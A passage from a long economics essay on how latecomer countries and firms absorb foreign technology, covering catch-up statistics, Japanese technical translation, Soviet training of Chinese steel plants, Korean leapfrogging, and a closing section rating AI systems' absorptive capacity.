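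Imam and Temple put little weight on the threshold, because its 95 per cent interval runs from 40 to 84 per cent of the American value and covers much of the distribution. When they instead divided countries at the median in each year, the waits were 79 years for the less-educated countries and 28 for the better-educated. With a test-based measure of cognitive skills, available for 69 countries, the waits were 42 and 28 years. They interpret this recurring difference as a gradual relationship rather than a tipping point. They do not claim that schooling causes it, because educated countries also tend to have better management, finance and infrastructure.

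The waiting times are less reliable than the contrast. They rest on the assumption that a country's chance of leaving its group depends on which group it is in and not on how long it has been there. When Imam and Temple measured moves over ten years instead of five, the average wait for all countries fell from 44 years to 30.

Education is also hard to separate from the size of the gap, because educated countries tend to start closer to the threshold for leaving the lowest group. A country at 60 per cent of the American level has a much shorter way to go than one at 20 per cent. When Imam and Temple allowed for each country's exact starting productivity, the link between human capital and leaving the group shrank by almost two thirds, and once they allowed for income as well it practically vanished. So part of the difference between 65 and 25 years comes from where the countries began.

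Human capital predicted productivity growth better. Of two countries with the same starting productivity, the one whose human-capital index was ten percentage points closer to the American value gained about 2 per cent more on the United States over five years. This result changed little when Imam and Temple added income and capital per worker. Both equations predict roughly this result if $c$ rises with education.

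One of their checks offers some support for Gerschenkron. They redrew the lines between the groups so that the lowest contained only countries below 20 per cent of the American level. About 60 per cent of those countries left the group within five years, and the average time to leave was just over eight years. Extreme backwardness therefore seems not to last long, but a country may need only a very small gain to cross the 20 per cent line, and data errors that look like catch-up are probably most common in the poorest countries.

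### Do later technologies spread faster?

In both equations, $c$ is fixed for a given level of education. But if newer technologies are easier to adopt, a latecomer today might catch up faster than one a century ago with the same gap and schooling.

Comparisons of early and late inventions within a study show that adoption lags shortened most in poor countries. The decline in the average lag across studies, from 45 years in Comin and Hobijn to 42 in Comin and Mestieri and 41 in Fink and colleagues, does not show that adoption became faster, because each figure is an average across technologies from about two centuries and the studies share a method and much of their data.

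Intensity of use, by contrast, diverged between rich and poor countries. Comin and Mestieri estimate that non-Western countries use technologies 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones, while Fink and colleagues estimate 53 per cent for developing economies. The two studies group countries differently and cover different technologies, so the higher figure is not evidence of progress. For inventions before 1990, Fink and colleagues found that relative intensity in developing economies was 0.29 per cent lower for each year later a technology was invented. At that rate, poor countries would use a technology invented in 1980 about a quarter less intensively, relative to rich ones, than one invented in 1880.

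A country may also use a technology sparingly for reasons unrelated to learning. Comin and Mestieri mention interest groups that get governments to restrict a technology, shortages of credit, and shortages of things the technology needs, such as roads for cars. Their estimates combine all of these, so a wide gap in use is weaker evidence for the capability school than it first appears.

Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the way researchers date inventions. Fink and colleagues date solar power to the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954, which gives an average lag of 56 years, and electric cars to a General Motors prototype shown in 1973, which gives 37 years. For much of that time, hardly anyone in any country, rich or poor, had a solar panel or an electric car worth buying. But they date 2G, 3G and 4G to their commercial launches in 1991, 2001 and 2009, and the average lags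 are eight, seven and two years. Lags counted from a product's launch will be shorter than lags counted from its invention in the laboratory. This difference in dating can't explain the whole speed-up, since personal computers, which also date from 1973 in the data, had an average lag of only 14 years.

Developing countries may have stopped catching up with advanced economies in how soon they get the newest technologies. Among technologies invented since 1990, the lag between invention and arrival fell by about 7 per cent for each later year of invention in advanced economies, but by only 5.4 per cent in developing ones. However, Fink and colleagues had only 12 observations for advanced economies in that period, and they advise caution.

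Imam and Temple found no sign that productivity is catching up faster, as it perhaps should be if technology now arrives sooner. Before 1995, 13 per cent of countries in the lowest productivity group left it every five years; from 1995 onwards, only 9 per cent did. The expected time to leave the group rose from 38 to 56 years. The difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that catch-up has sped up since the spread of the internet and global supply chains.

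Their comparison of capital with productivity is consistent with this. They ranked countries by capital relative to output, by human capital and by total factor productivity (TFP), and divided each ranking into four groups in the same way. Countries took an average of 16 years to leave the lowest group for capital, 32 for human capital and 44 for TFP. Poor countries have acquired equipment, and even schooling, faster than they have learned to use them as productively as frontier countries do.

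### Why country averages cannot settle it for one industry

All this evidence is about countries, but the theories are largely about what happens in individual plants, such as a new mill or car factory. A country's average productivity can rise without any plant becoming more productive. Suppose its farms are at 10 per cent of the leader's productivity and its factories at 50 per cent. If the share of the country's resources that goes to factories rises from 20 to 40 per cent, its average productivity rises from 18 to 26 per cent of the leader's, even though no farm or factory has improved.

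Conversely, a country's average productivity can rise slowly even when each of its industries learns quickly. If a country opened one new industry every five years, and each went from a tenth to half of the leader's productivity in two years, the national average would still rise slowly over several decades. An economist who fitted the equations to that average would wrongly conclude that the country was slow to learn, when it was actually slow to start new industries. The difference matters to a latecomer considering a single plant.

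Average schooling is also hard to apply to a single firm. The 1.78-year threshold refers to the average across all adults, most of whom will never work in the new industry. Osaka Spinning needed only Yamanobe and a group of trainees who could follow him, and it could choose them. A firm in a poorly educated country may therefore have a much higher $c$ than the country itself, if it can recruit enough capable people at home or abroad.

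Adoption lags also vary more across technologies than across countries. Fink and colleagues found that the identity of the technology alone accounts for 58 per cent of the variation in lags, while the identity of the country accounts for 28 per cent. Part of the 58 per cent reflects the faster spread of newer technologies. Even so, a country does not seem to adopt all technologies at the same speed.

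Use of a single technology also varies widely between countries. Oxygen steelmaking, which Fink and colleagues date to 1950, reached the 35 countries in their estimates an average of 14 years later. Intensity of use was about 7 per cent of the advanced economies' average at the tenth percentile of those countries and about 110 per cent at the ninetieth. These figures don't measure how well steelworks ran the process.

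The industry data that Griffith and colleagues used are closer to what is needed. But their equation assumed the logarithmic form, and their sample covered rich countries, where the gaps are usually too small for the choice of equation to make much difference. To choose between the equations for steel, for example, a researcher would have to follow many new steelworks from the day they opened, some close to the best practice of their time and some very far from it. The researcher would also need to know what the staff could do before they started. Otherwise, if a plant was far behind and learned slowly, the researcher could not tell from productivity figures alone whether the size of the gap or a lack of trained people had held it back.

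## Are books and machines enough without training?

Two studies help show which forms of know-how a latecomer needs. One tracks the technical books that reached nineteenth-century Japan, and the other tracks the Soviet machines and instructors that reached Chinese steel plants.

### Technical books in Japanese

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. They counted works on industry, technology, applied science, commerce and agriculture, but not pure science or medicine. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

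Readers of Japanese were not much better off until the state stepped in. Translation was hard because Japanese had no words for things like the steam engine or the telegraph, and translators needed to agree on new ones. Government translators coined them from Chinese characters that literate Japanese already knew, so a telegraph became *denshin*, or "electric message". A small English–Japanese dictionary came out in 1862 and a much larger one, with far more technical terms, in 1871.

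The state also paid for much of the translation. Juhász and colleagues looked for biographies of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885, and 74 per cent of those they found had worked for the government. Private publishers had little reason to pay for a translation that a rival could paraphrase. The number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, more than there had been in German in 1870.

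The share of manufactured goods in Japan's exports stayed flat until 1883, then tripled by 1896. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and carried out many of its main reforms by 1875, so those changes don't easily explain the timing. The arrival of the books fits the timing better. But two national trends rising together is weak evidence that one caused the other, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries.

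### What each industry could learn from Britain

They needed to know which industries had the most to gain from British technology. They could not simply count the translations for each industry, because translators may have favoured industries that were going to succeed anyway. Instead, they measured how closely the vocabulary of each industry's English-language manuals, 460 in all, matched that of British patent summaries from 1780 to 1852:

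$$\text{patent relevance}_i = \frac{\sum_j P_j M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_j P_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j M_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $P_j$ is how often term $j$ appears in the patents and $M_{ij}$ is how often it appears in the manuals of industry $i$, with less weight on terms that are common everywhere. The score is 0 if the two share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Suppose "spindle" and "hearth" were the only terms, with weights of 3 and 1 in the patents. A yarn manual with weights of 4 and 1 would score 0.997, and a charcoal manual that contained only "hearth" would score 0.32. Real scores are much lower because the vocabulary is huge. Textile yarn had the highest score, 0.146, and lead had one of the lowest, 0.007.

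In Japan, exports from an industry whose score was one standard deviation higher grew 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and about 1910, and the industry's productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. Juhász and colleagues inferred productivity from trade, reasoning that a country that sells an unusually large amount of a product, given its location and its customers' demand, is probably good at making it.

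Japan's exports grew faster in the industries with the most to learn from Britain only after the books appeared. Between 1875 and 1880, exports grew more slowly in those industries than in others. From 1875 to 1890, there was no clear relationship between export growth and how much an industry had to learn, and from 1875 to 1895 the relationship was clearly positive.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When Juhász and colleagues measured growth from 1875, a one-standard-deviation increase in patent relevance was associated with growth only 2.8 percentage points a year faster up to 1895, and 1.4 points faster up to 1910. These estimates cover fewer industries and a different period, but they are far below the main estimate of 12 points. Even in the main estimate, patent relevance explains only about 11 per cent of the variation in export growth among Japanese industries.

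Using trade data for 37 countries and colonies, Juhász and colleagues found that industries with higher patent relevance had slower export growth on average outside Japan. The relationship was −7.0 points in places that spoke none of the four main technical languages. It was 7.8 points higher, or about 0.8 points, in places that spoke one and so already had the books. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan gained more because it started late and had more to learn. This is plausible, but it also means that access to books did not reliably produce growth on the Japanese scale.

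### What else reached Japan

Before 1868, a Japanese official sent abroad to buy equipment advised also bringing home "a live machine", by which he meant a foreign instructor. The government that took power that year hired about 2,400 foreigners, who provided 9,506 person-years of training and advice. It also opened an engineering college in 1871, where students read British manuals and spent long periods working in mines and companies. Boys' enrolment in elementary school rose from 40 per cent in 1874 to 91 per cent in 1890.

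Juhász and colleagues argue that most of these reforms came too early to explain a sudden change in the 1880s. This argument is stronger against reforms with immediate effects, such as opening a port, than against training. A student who entered the engineering college in the 1870s would have had a few years of practical experience by the time manufactured exports took off. Patent relevance cannot separate the effect of written knowledge from that of training, because an industry with a lot of British technology to read about also had a lot to learn from a British foreman.

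Some readers may also have known a good deal already. Tanimoto (2020), in *Introduction and diffusion*, describes how artisans, merchants, wealthy farmers and family networks spread weaving techniques across Japan between 1603 and 1868. A weaver who read about a new loom in 1885 was therefore not a beginner. This matters because most of the ten industries with the highest patent relevance involve textiles. However, Juhász and colleagues got similar results when they excluded textiles, which weakens this objection. Old craft skills also cannot explain why growth came so late, though they may have made the books more useful.

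India's 1891 census counted about 386,000 Indians who could read English, or 0.14 per cent of the population. Juhász and colleagues treat such low numbers as a sign that technical knowledge was out of reach. But a cotton industry does not need millions of people who can read a spinning manual, and Osaka Spinning got its translations from one manager. India's 386,000 readers should have been plenty, so reading was probably not the main obstacle. India may instead have lacked ways for those who could read the manuals to teach those who ran the machines.

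Juhász and colleagues cite Braguinsky's finding that Japanese mills with at least one college-educated engineer had higher total factor productivity and higher returns on assets in 1893 and 1898. These mills also had many more spindles, and a large, profitable mill can more easily afford an engineer. Hiring an engineer may therefore have been a result of a mill's success as well as a cause of it.

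Competition makes the comparison even harder. *Spinning Tales about Japanese Cotton Spinning* (2015) argues that historians may have overstated how easily the best technology spread and how much of that spread was "slavish imitation". It finds that competition, including the movement of assets between firms, played an important role. If the best managers took over weaker mills and also hired the best engineers, a comparison of mills in 1898 would overstate the engineers' effect. A fairer test needs instructors who went to some plants and not others for reasons unrelated to how good the plants were.

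### Soviet machines with and without instructors

Such a test came about by accident in China. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build copies of Soviet factories. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 of the steel plants until 2000. Each plant was supposed to receive modern Soviet machinery, blueprints, and training from Soviet experts, who were to stay for about three years. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and planning, taught supervisors quality control and how to manage workers, and taught technicians how to operate the new machines.

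While they waited, the plants ran on old Chinese equipment. The wait was often long because Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of the equipment. The experts first had to learn to use machines that were new even to them, and their translators had to learn Chinese. In July 1960, after a political quarrel with China, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

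Plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The equipment for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan. The instructors reached Baotou in 1958 and had to go home before they could visit Tangshan. When Gardner Clark, an American expert on the industry, visited in the early 1960s, he found systematic quality control at Baotou, but workers at Tangshan were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and producing a huge amount of scrap.

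What a plant received therefore depended largely on Soviet accidents and delays, not on how promising it was. Chinese officials could not easily redirect help to their favourite plants, because most of the machines and experts were specific to one plant. Consistent with this, plants that would get machines and training had an average of 380 engineers in the year before the transfer, compared with 360 in those that would get only machines and 370 in those that would get neither. The groups were also similar in output, productivity, distance from coal and the dates when Soviet help was due, and they had followed similar trends for the previous five years.

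This is close to random assignment but not equivalent to it, because officials may have influenced the order of deliveries in ways that the records do not show. The plants also belonged to only 20 industrial clusters, so there were probably fewer independent accidents than plants. Giorcelli and Li allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error.

The table indexes their estimates so that plants without Soviet help equal 100 in every year. Crude steel was a higher-quality product than pig iron.

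| Years after transfer | Total output, machines only | Total output, machines and training | Crude steel, machines only | Crude steel, machines and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 108 | 101 | 102 |
| 5 | 109 | 119 | 112 | 118 |
| 10 | 111 | 122 | 109 | 130 |
| 20 | 106 | 126 | 102 | 126 |
| 40 | 101 | 150 | – | – |

Machines alone helped for a while. After seven years, total output in these plants was about 12 per cent higher than in plants without Soviet help, but from the twentieth year the difference was no longer statistically significant. Giorcelli and Li, in a summary of an earlier version of the study, put the working life of the Soviet equipment at about 20 years, which is roughly how long the advantage lasted.

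The plants with training pulled further ahead. They used similar numbers of workers and amounts of coke and iron, so most of their extra output came from higher productivity. After 40 years, they were about 46 per cent more productive than plants that had received only machines.

New machines without training did not reduce waste. Plants that received training scrapped about 7 per cent less steel than the machines-only plants after five years and 16 per cent less after 20. The share of output that their customers rejected was 5.6 percentage points lower after five years and 19.1 points lower after 20.

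### What the instructors taught

Some of what the instructors taught was simple. Systematic sampling let a plant measure the chemical composition of hot metal in two minutes instead of 50, soon enough to correct a batch before it was spoiled. The instructors also taught engineers to service machines before they broke down. After five years, the planned share of maintenance was about 15 percentage points higher in the trained plants than in those with only machines, and the share of operating hours lost to unexpected stoppages was about 18 points lower.

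The larger difference came when the Soviet equipment went out of date. Steelmakers elsewhere were adopting the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon, and continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs or bars. Twenty years after the transfer, trained plants were 65 percentage points more likely than machines-only plants to use the oxygen process and 78 points more likely to use continuous casting. China had little access to Western technology at the time, so the plants had to develop much of this themselves. Machines-only plants were no more likely to adopt either method than plants that had received nothing.

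The groups of plants started with similar numbers of engineers, so engineers were not just a sign that a plant was already better. The trained plants later employed more engineers and opened their own technical schools, so by then their engineers were partly a result of the training. The trained plants' output gain over machines-only plants was roughly 10 per cent in the first decade and 49 per cent after 40 years. The first figure is a better guide to the instructors' own contribution, because the second includes what the plants built on that start.

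The study cannot show what training would have done without new machines, because no plant received training alone. It also cannot separate the effects of technical teaching from those of lessons in management. Giorcelli and Li acknowledge that a command economy is an unusual setting. None of the plants closed, and managers worked mainly to meet output targets. Managers could have misreported output, although customers would have noticed large discrepancies in the steel they received. Perhaps most importantly, the machines-only plants could not hire foreign replacements for the instructors who had left. Firms in an open economy could hire them, which might narrow the gap with trained plants, though Cohen and Levinthal doubted that hired experts could fully make up for missing knowledge inside a firm.

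The results seem to extend beyond steel. Across all the industries in the programme, firms that received training had 52 per cent more value added between 1998 and 2013 than those that received only machines. The machines-only firms were no better off than firms that received nothing.

### How the two cases fit together

Juhász and colleagues found that the number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet China's income per head was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950. They conclude that technical books in a country's own language are necessary for development but not sufficient, and they blame Mao's policies for the poor results.

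The steel plants show that politics was not the only problem. All 304 were in the same country, with the same government and the same growing national stock of books. The machines-only plants were also supposed to get blueprints, though the Soviet experts took documents with them when they left. Machines and written instructions gave these plants only a temporary lead. Other carriers of codified knowledge, including AI models, may also fall short without training, although AI models can answer questions and books cannot.

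It is probably too strong to call translated books "necessary" in Japan's case. The evidence suggests that they helped industries with a lot to learn from Britain, but Japan was also importing machines and teachers, and the evidence does not show how those industries would have done with those alone.

Juhász and colleagues say their explanation has a Gerschenkronian twist, because the Japanese state supplied something that private firms would not, much as the Russian state had supplied capital. But in other poor regions, industries with more British technology to borrow did not grow faster, and some estimates suggest they grew more slowly, so having a lot to borrow was evidently not an advantage by itself. Cohen and Levinthal's theory explains this better, because it treats a shared language as the most basic kind of prior knowledge. The Japanese evidence therefore favours their account of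 how learning works, but it also supports Gerschenkron's view that a state can provide a missing prerequisite.

The Chinese evidence counts against Gerschenkron's hope that modern machinery could make up for a shortage of skilled workers, and best fits the technological capability school. In Bell and Pavitt's terms, machines gave a plant more production capacity, while training gave it the technological capability to improve its methods and replace its equipment.

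The machines-only plants present a difficulty for the capability school. They had 20 years of production experience and the same output targets as the trained plants, yet they did not teach themselves to adopt the next generation of technology. The school's proponents could reply that these plants did not try hard enough, while Cohen and Levinthal could reply that the plants knew too little for effort to help. The study's evidence fits both explanations, because the Soviet instructors brought technical knowledge and also encouraged the plants they trained to set up laboratories to look for better methods.

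## Does existing industry help or hinder a latecomer?

China's trained steel plants adopted oxygen furnaces after learning to run the older kind well, so experience with one technology seems to have helped them with the next. But in Veblen's example of the British railways, small sidings made it harder to switch to bigger wagons. Economists disagree in a similar way about whole industries. Some hold that a new industry grows fastest where related industries already exist, meaning ones whose skills, inputs or suppliers overlap with its own. Others hold that old plant and old habits slow down the firms that have them and leave an opening for newcomers.

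### Measuring relatedness from exports

Nobody has a full list of the skills each industry needs, so Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007), in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, used trade data to infer how related products are. They reasoned that if countries that export one product well usually export another well too, the two probably need similar things. They counted a country as an effective exporter of a product if the product's share of the country's exports was larger than its share of world exports. If shirts are 2 per cent of a country's exports and 1 per cent of the world's, the country counts as an effective exporter of shirts.

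The proximity of two products $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\varphi_{ij} = \min\{P(i \mid j),\, P(j \mid i)\}$$

where $P(i \mid j)$ is the share of countries passing for $j$ that also pass for $i$. Suppose 20 countries pass for shirts, ten pass for coats and eight pass for both. Then 80 per cent of coat exporters also export shirts, but only 40 per cent of shirt exporters also export coats, so the proximity is 0.4. Using the lower figure prevents a product that almost every country exports from looking close to everything.

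Hidalgo and colleagues judged how well placed a country is to start exporting coats by adding up the proximities between coats and the products the country already exports well, then dividing by the sum of proximities between coats and all products. They called the result density. Suppose the only other products are shirts, trousers and copper, with proximities to coats of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. A country that exports shirts and copper has a density of 0.5, while one that exports only copper has a density of 0.1. The first country should be more likely to start exporting coats.

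They tested this prediction on 775 products by taking the countries that were far below the threshold for each product in 1990 and checking which had passed it by 1995. For 79 per cent of products, the countries that passed had started with a higher average density than those that did not. The chance of passing within five years was almost nil if the country's nearest existing strength had a proximity of 0.1 to the product, and about 15 per cent if the proximity was 0.8. *Productive Ecosystems and the Arrow of Development* (2018) also calls the method a good predictor of which products a country will add.

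Even a 15 per cent chance over five years is low for any particular product. If that chance never changed, the average wait would be about 33 years. But a country with ten such products within reach would have about an 80 per cent chance of entering at least one within five years, if the chances were independent. Relatedness therefore predicts the sort of industry a country will enter next better than it predicts when the country will enter a given one.

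Some countries have many more products within reach than others. Metal products, machinery and chemicals form a dense core, while most of what poor countries export lies at the edge, with few close neighbours. Hidalgo and colleagues simulated what would happen if countries could repeatedly add every product above a minimum proximity to one they already exported. With the minimum at 0.6, South Korea filled the core in four rounds while Chile spread very slowly. At 0.65, Chile did not spread at all. The rounds do not correspond to any number of years, and the simulation rules out jumps to distant products by assumption.

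### Shared knowledge or shared resources?

The same countries can export two products for reasons unrelated to know-how. Bananas and pineapples need a similar climate, and exporters of any fresh fruit can use the same cold stores. Shared cold stores may help a country enter an industry without making anyone there learn faster. Hidalgo and colleagues deliberately left the cause open, allowing for institutions, infrastructure and physical resources as well as technology. This is sensible for predicting exports, but it makes their results only weak evidence for Cohen and Levinthal's theory, which is about related knowledge.

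The export threshold also measures specialisation rather than skill. Nomaler and Verspagen (2022), in *Some New Views on Product Space and Related Diversification*, point out that a country cannot, by definition, specialise in every product. A country can also pass the threshold just because its other exports fall. Suppose coats are 0.6 per cent of a country's exports and 1 per cent of the world's. If the copper mines that earn half its export income close, coats rise to 1.2 per cent of its exports and the country passes, even though it has not become better at making coats.

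*Predicting the Emergence of the EV Industry* (2025) applies the method to electric vehicles in both firms and regions. Comparing firms shows the effect of know-how more clearly than comparing regions, because two firms in the same country share its ports, climate and laws.

### Radio makers and television

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Dominance by birthright* (Klepper and Simons, 2000), which uses data on the earlier experience of every American radio manufacturer and on the survival and innovation of every firm that entered the American television set industry. The more experienced radio makers were more likely to start making television sets. Radio makers that did so generally survived longer, won larger market shares and innovated more than the other entrants, and they came to dominate the industry.

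Part of the radio makers' advantage may have been commercial, since they already had brands and dealers. This could explain their market shares and survival, but it explains their innovation less well, which suggests that knowledge of radio also helped. Or the most experienced radio makers may simply have been well-run firms that would have succeeded at anything. Klepper and Simons's evidence still bears more directly on the theory than export data do, because it covers what firms did after entering the industry.

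None of these firms was a latecomer from a poor country trying to reach a distant frontier. They competed mainly with one another, and their inherited advantage did not last. The South Korean company LG eventually acquired Zenith, which had made radios before televisions.

### Windows of opportunity

In 1988 the economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete offered a reason why a newcomer might overtake firms like Zenith. They argued that what a firm needs to enter an industry changes as the technology ages. Yoguel's *Presentación* (2015), which introduces a reprint of their article, describes how each requirement changes over four phases.

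| What an entrant needs | Introduction | Early growth | Late growth | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for plant and equipment | Least | Rising | Rising | Most |
| Practical skill and experience | Little | Rising | Most | Falling |
| Scientific and technical knowledge | Most | Falling | Falling | Least |
| Good location, including skilled people nearby | Most | Falling | Falling | Least |

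A latecomer can enter an industry most easily when it is either new or mature. Entering a mature industry takes little science but a lot of capital, and the industry has little growth left. In a new industry nobody has much experience, and firms can produce small batches on general-purpose machines. Perez and Soete called such an opening a window of opportunity, but they thought an early entrant needed scientists, engineers and reasonable infrastructure to use it. In their model, the cost of entry rises towards infinity as a firm's relevant knowledge falls towards zero. Yoguel adds that most developing countries lack the necessary concentration of highly trained people.

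Established firms may have good reasons to delay adopting a new method, which gives latecomers an opening. Suppose the existing method costs the leader 100 per unit and a latecomer 130, while a new method costs either of them 120 at first and gets 10 per cent cheaper with each year of use. The latecomer gains by switching immediately. The leader would be worse off for two years, at 120 and then 108, and better off only in the third, at 97. If it waits, it avoids those losses but falls behind in experience with the new method. The leader may see the new method's value clearly and still decide to wait, unlike a firm in Cohen and Levinthal's lockout, which stays out of a new field because it cannot see the field's value.

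At 120, the latecomer still cannot undercut the leader, so Keun Lee, an economist at Seoul National University, thinks that few latecomers would take the risk without subsidies. *Economics of Technological Leapfrogging* (Lee, 2019) describes the two main dangers as choosing the wrong technology and failing to find buyers for the first products.

### Six Korean industries

Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, looked for leapfrogging in six South Korean industries. They measured catch-up by world market share and found three patterns.

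| Pattern | Industries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Following the leaders' path | Consumer electronics, personal computers, machine tools | Electronics firms licensed mature technology |
| Skipping a stage | Memory chips, cars | Samsung started with the 64-kilobit chip |
| Creating a new path | Mobile phones | Korea adopted a digital system that no country yet used |

Lee and Lim counted the last two patterns as leapfrogging. The Korean government wanted memory-chip firms to start with the 1-kilobit chip and work upwards, but in the early 1980s Samsung skipped the 1- to 16-kilobit chips, just as the world industry was moving from 16 to 64. According to *Making a Technological Catch-up* (Lee, 2005), Samsung bought the design of its 64-kilobit chip from a foreign company and copied a factory of the Japanese firm Sharp, with help from a small company that had built it. When Japanese firms refused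 to license the next chip, Samsung's team in Silicon Valley designed one. In November 1994, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Korean firms had caught up with the world's best makers of memory chips.

Hyundai skipped a stage with its Alpha engine. When the project began in 1984, most engines had carburettors, but Hyundai saw that the industry was moving to electronic fuel injection and developed a fuel-injected engine instead.

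Korea's government backed CDMA, a newer method of sharing radio frequencies among many mobile phone calls, instead of adopting the established European system. It did so despite strong reservations from Samsung and LG. A state research institute identified Qualcomm, then a small American company, as a partner, and the Koreans signed a contract with it in 1991. Two years later the government made CDMA the national standard, which guaranteed the manufacturers a home market.

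### Which technologies suited a leap

Lee and Lim emphasised how predictable a technology's path is. Samsung knew that the 256-kilobit chip would follow the 64-kilobit one, so it could aim at a known target. The path of mobile phone technology was harder to predict, and the state shared the risk. Digital television fell between the two. In *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging*, Lee, Lim and Song (2005) argue that digital television suited latecomers because the industry agreed on a technical standard before there was a market, so firms knew fairly early what to build. Before the Americans settled on a standard, the Korean consortium assigned different companies to follow different candidates.

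Rapid technological change also helps latecomers because it makes the leader's accumulated experience less valuable, though it raises the risk. Lee therefore advises latecomers to begin with technologies in which knowledge soon becomes outdated, such as information technology, and to leave those in which it stays useful for a long time, such as pharmaceuticals, until later.

Access to foreign knowledge mattered in every pattern. Lee and Lim disagreed with Perez and Soete on this point, because Korean firms entered by collaborating with foreign companies rather than generating the knowledge themselves. The path followers in consumer electronics and computers did well while foreign firms would license mature technology, but their catch-up slowed or stopped once licences became expensive or hard to get. Hyundai and Samsung got around similar refusals by hiring specialists. Hyundai, for example,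 hired the British engine consultancy Ricardo.

### How far the Korean firms leapt

The leaps seem smaller given the firms' earlier experience. Samsung had been assembling memory chips since the 1970s. Hyundai had made cars for about sixteen years before it started on the Alpha engine, and needed another seven to finish it. Samsung and LG had long made analogue televisions, and about 60 per cent of the production process was the same for digital ones. Lee accepts this, and thinks that a firm with manufacturing experience can jump between generations of technology within an industry more easily and with less risk than it can jump into a distant industry. He advises firms that are far behind to build up some absorptive capacity before they try leapfrogging.

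On this evidence, leapfrogging is not really an alternative to relatedness. But a simple theory of relatedness does not explain why Japanese firms, which had even more related experience than Korean ones, lost their lead. They had developed the first high-definition television system in the 1980s, but it was analogue. In 1994 the Japanese government tried to change to digital, and the firms that had invested heavily in the analogue system stopped it. Korean firms also knew how to make televisions, so the Japanese were held back by their commitment to the analogue standard rather than by their experience as such.

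Lee also describes a patent study that found that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei at first drew heavily on the patents of its Swedish rival Ericsson, then relied on them less as it developed its own technology. He concludes that latecomers have to imitate first and diverge later, because "you cannot catch up if you just keep catching-up". That may be true of overtaking the leader, but most latecomers would be content to get close, and half of the industries Lee and Lim studied gained market share by following.

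Market share is a doubtful measure in any case. According to Lee, after China taxed imported telephone switches, the share of its market held by local firms and joint ventures rose from 63 per cent in 1995 to 95 per cent in 1997. Their engineers cannot have improved that much in two years. The leapfrogging literature also has the same problem as the case studies of Hyundai, since both chose cases that had succeeded.

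Other researchers have widened the idea of a window beyond new technology. Lee and Franco Malerba added changes in demand and in government policy. Lema, Fu and Rabellotti (2020), in *Green windows of opportunity*, emphasise institutional changes that create demand for green technologies. The wider definition makes the concept more realistic but harder to test, because a historian can probably find some change shortly before any success.

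### Entry and speed

Existing industry should help most when the new product uses the same skills, parts and suppliers as the old one, as television did for radio makers. It hinders when the new technology makes large past investments worthless, or when a firm cannot change its own equipment unless other firms change theirs. A newcomer can then get ahead if it has enough related experience to build the product, somebody to learn from, and customers for its expensive early output. Hyundai entered from construction with little related experience, but it then needed decades to catch up.

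The infant-industry calculation helps to separate a latecomer's starting costs from how quickly they fall. A latecomer that starts with twice the leader's costs could need ten years to catch up, but it needs fewer than four if related experience reduces its starting costs to 1.3 times the leader's. If the existing and new industries share only a port or a climate, the latecomer's costs may also start lower, but there is no reason to expect them to fall faster afterwards.

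A new technology can also lower a latecomer's starting costs to 1.3 times the leader's, because the leader has little experience of it either. But in a young industry the leader may also learn quickly. If the leader's costs fall by 8 per cent a year instead of 3, and the latecomer's fall by 10 per cent, the latecomer needs about thirteen years to catch up, longer than in the old industry, where it started much further behind. It catches up in under four years only if the leader stays with the old method and improves it slowly, as the Japanese television makers did. The speed of a leap therefore depends partly on how long the leader takes to switch, which the latecomer does not control.

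## How an AI scores on prior knowledge and learning

Under Cohen and Levinthal's theory, an AI model entering a physical industry should learn quickly because it has read about nearly every related industry, although it has not worked in any of them.

The borrower to score is the whole system that does the work: a model, its tools and notes, and often a team of agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks with little supervision). The model alone would score lower because it usually retains nothing from one job to the next.

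The table covers the three abilities in Cohen and Levinthal's definition, what they thought these abilities depended on, and effort, which Kim emphasised. The scores are rough judgements rather than measurements, and a few could be out of date within months.

| Component | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prior related knowledge | Very high for written knowledge | No practice in a plant |
| Diversity of knowledge | Very high | Copies of a model all know the same things |
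| Assimilating | Very high where feedback is fast | Few factories give such feedback |
| Recognising what is valuable | Fair | Misses key findings |
| Applying | Fair and rising | Open-ended work |
| Intensity of effort | High | Often stops at a first attempt |
| Keeping what it learns about one organisation | Low, or fair with good notes | Depends on what people write down |

### What a model knows at the start

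In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, materials science, biology and law. They built the tasks with 14 specialist suppliers so that each would resemble real work in its field. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, a field with an enormous amount of written material to learn from. A model's knowledge can therefore be very broad but uneven. The test also focuses on fields where its makers expect the best models to be most useful, which do not include running a factory.

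Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judged that it almost matched most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That standard leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. He thought the model's remaining gaps were no longer simple errors and had become harder to describe.

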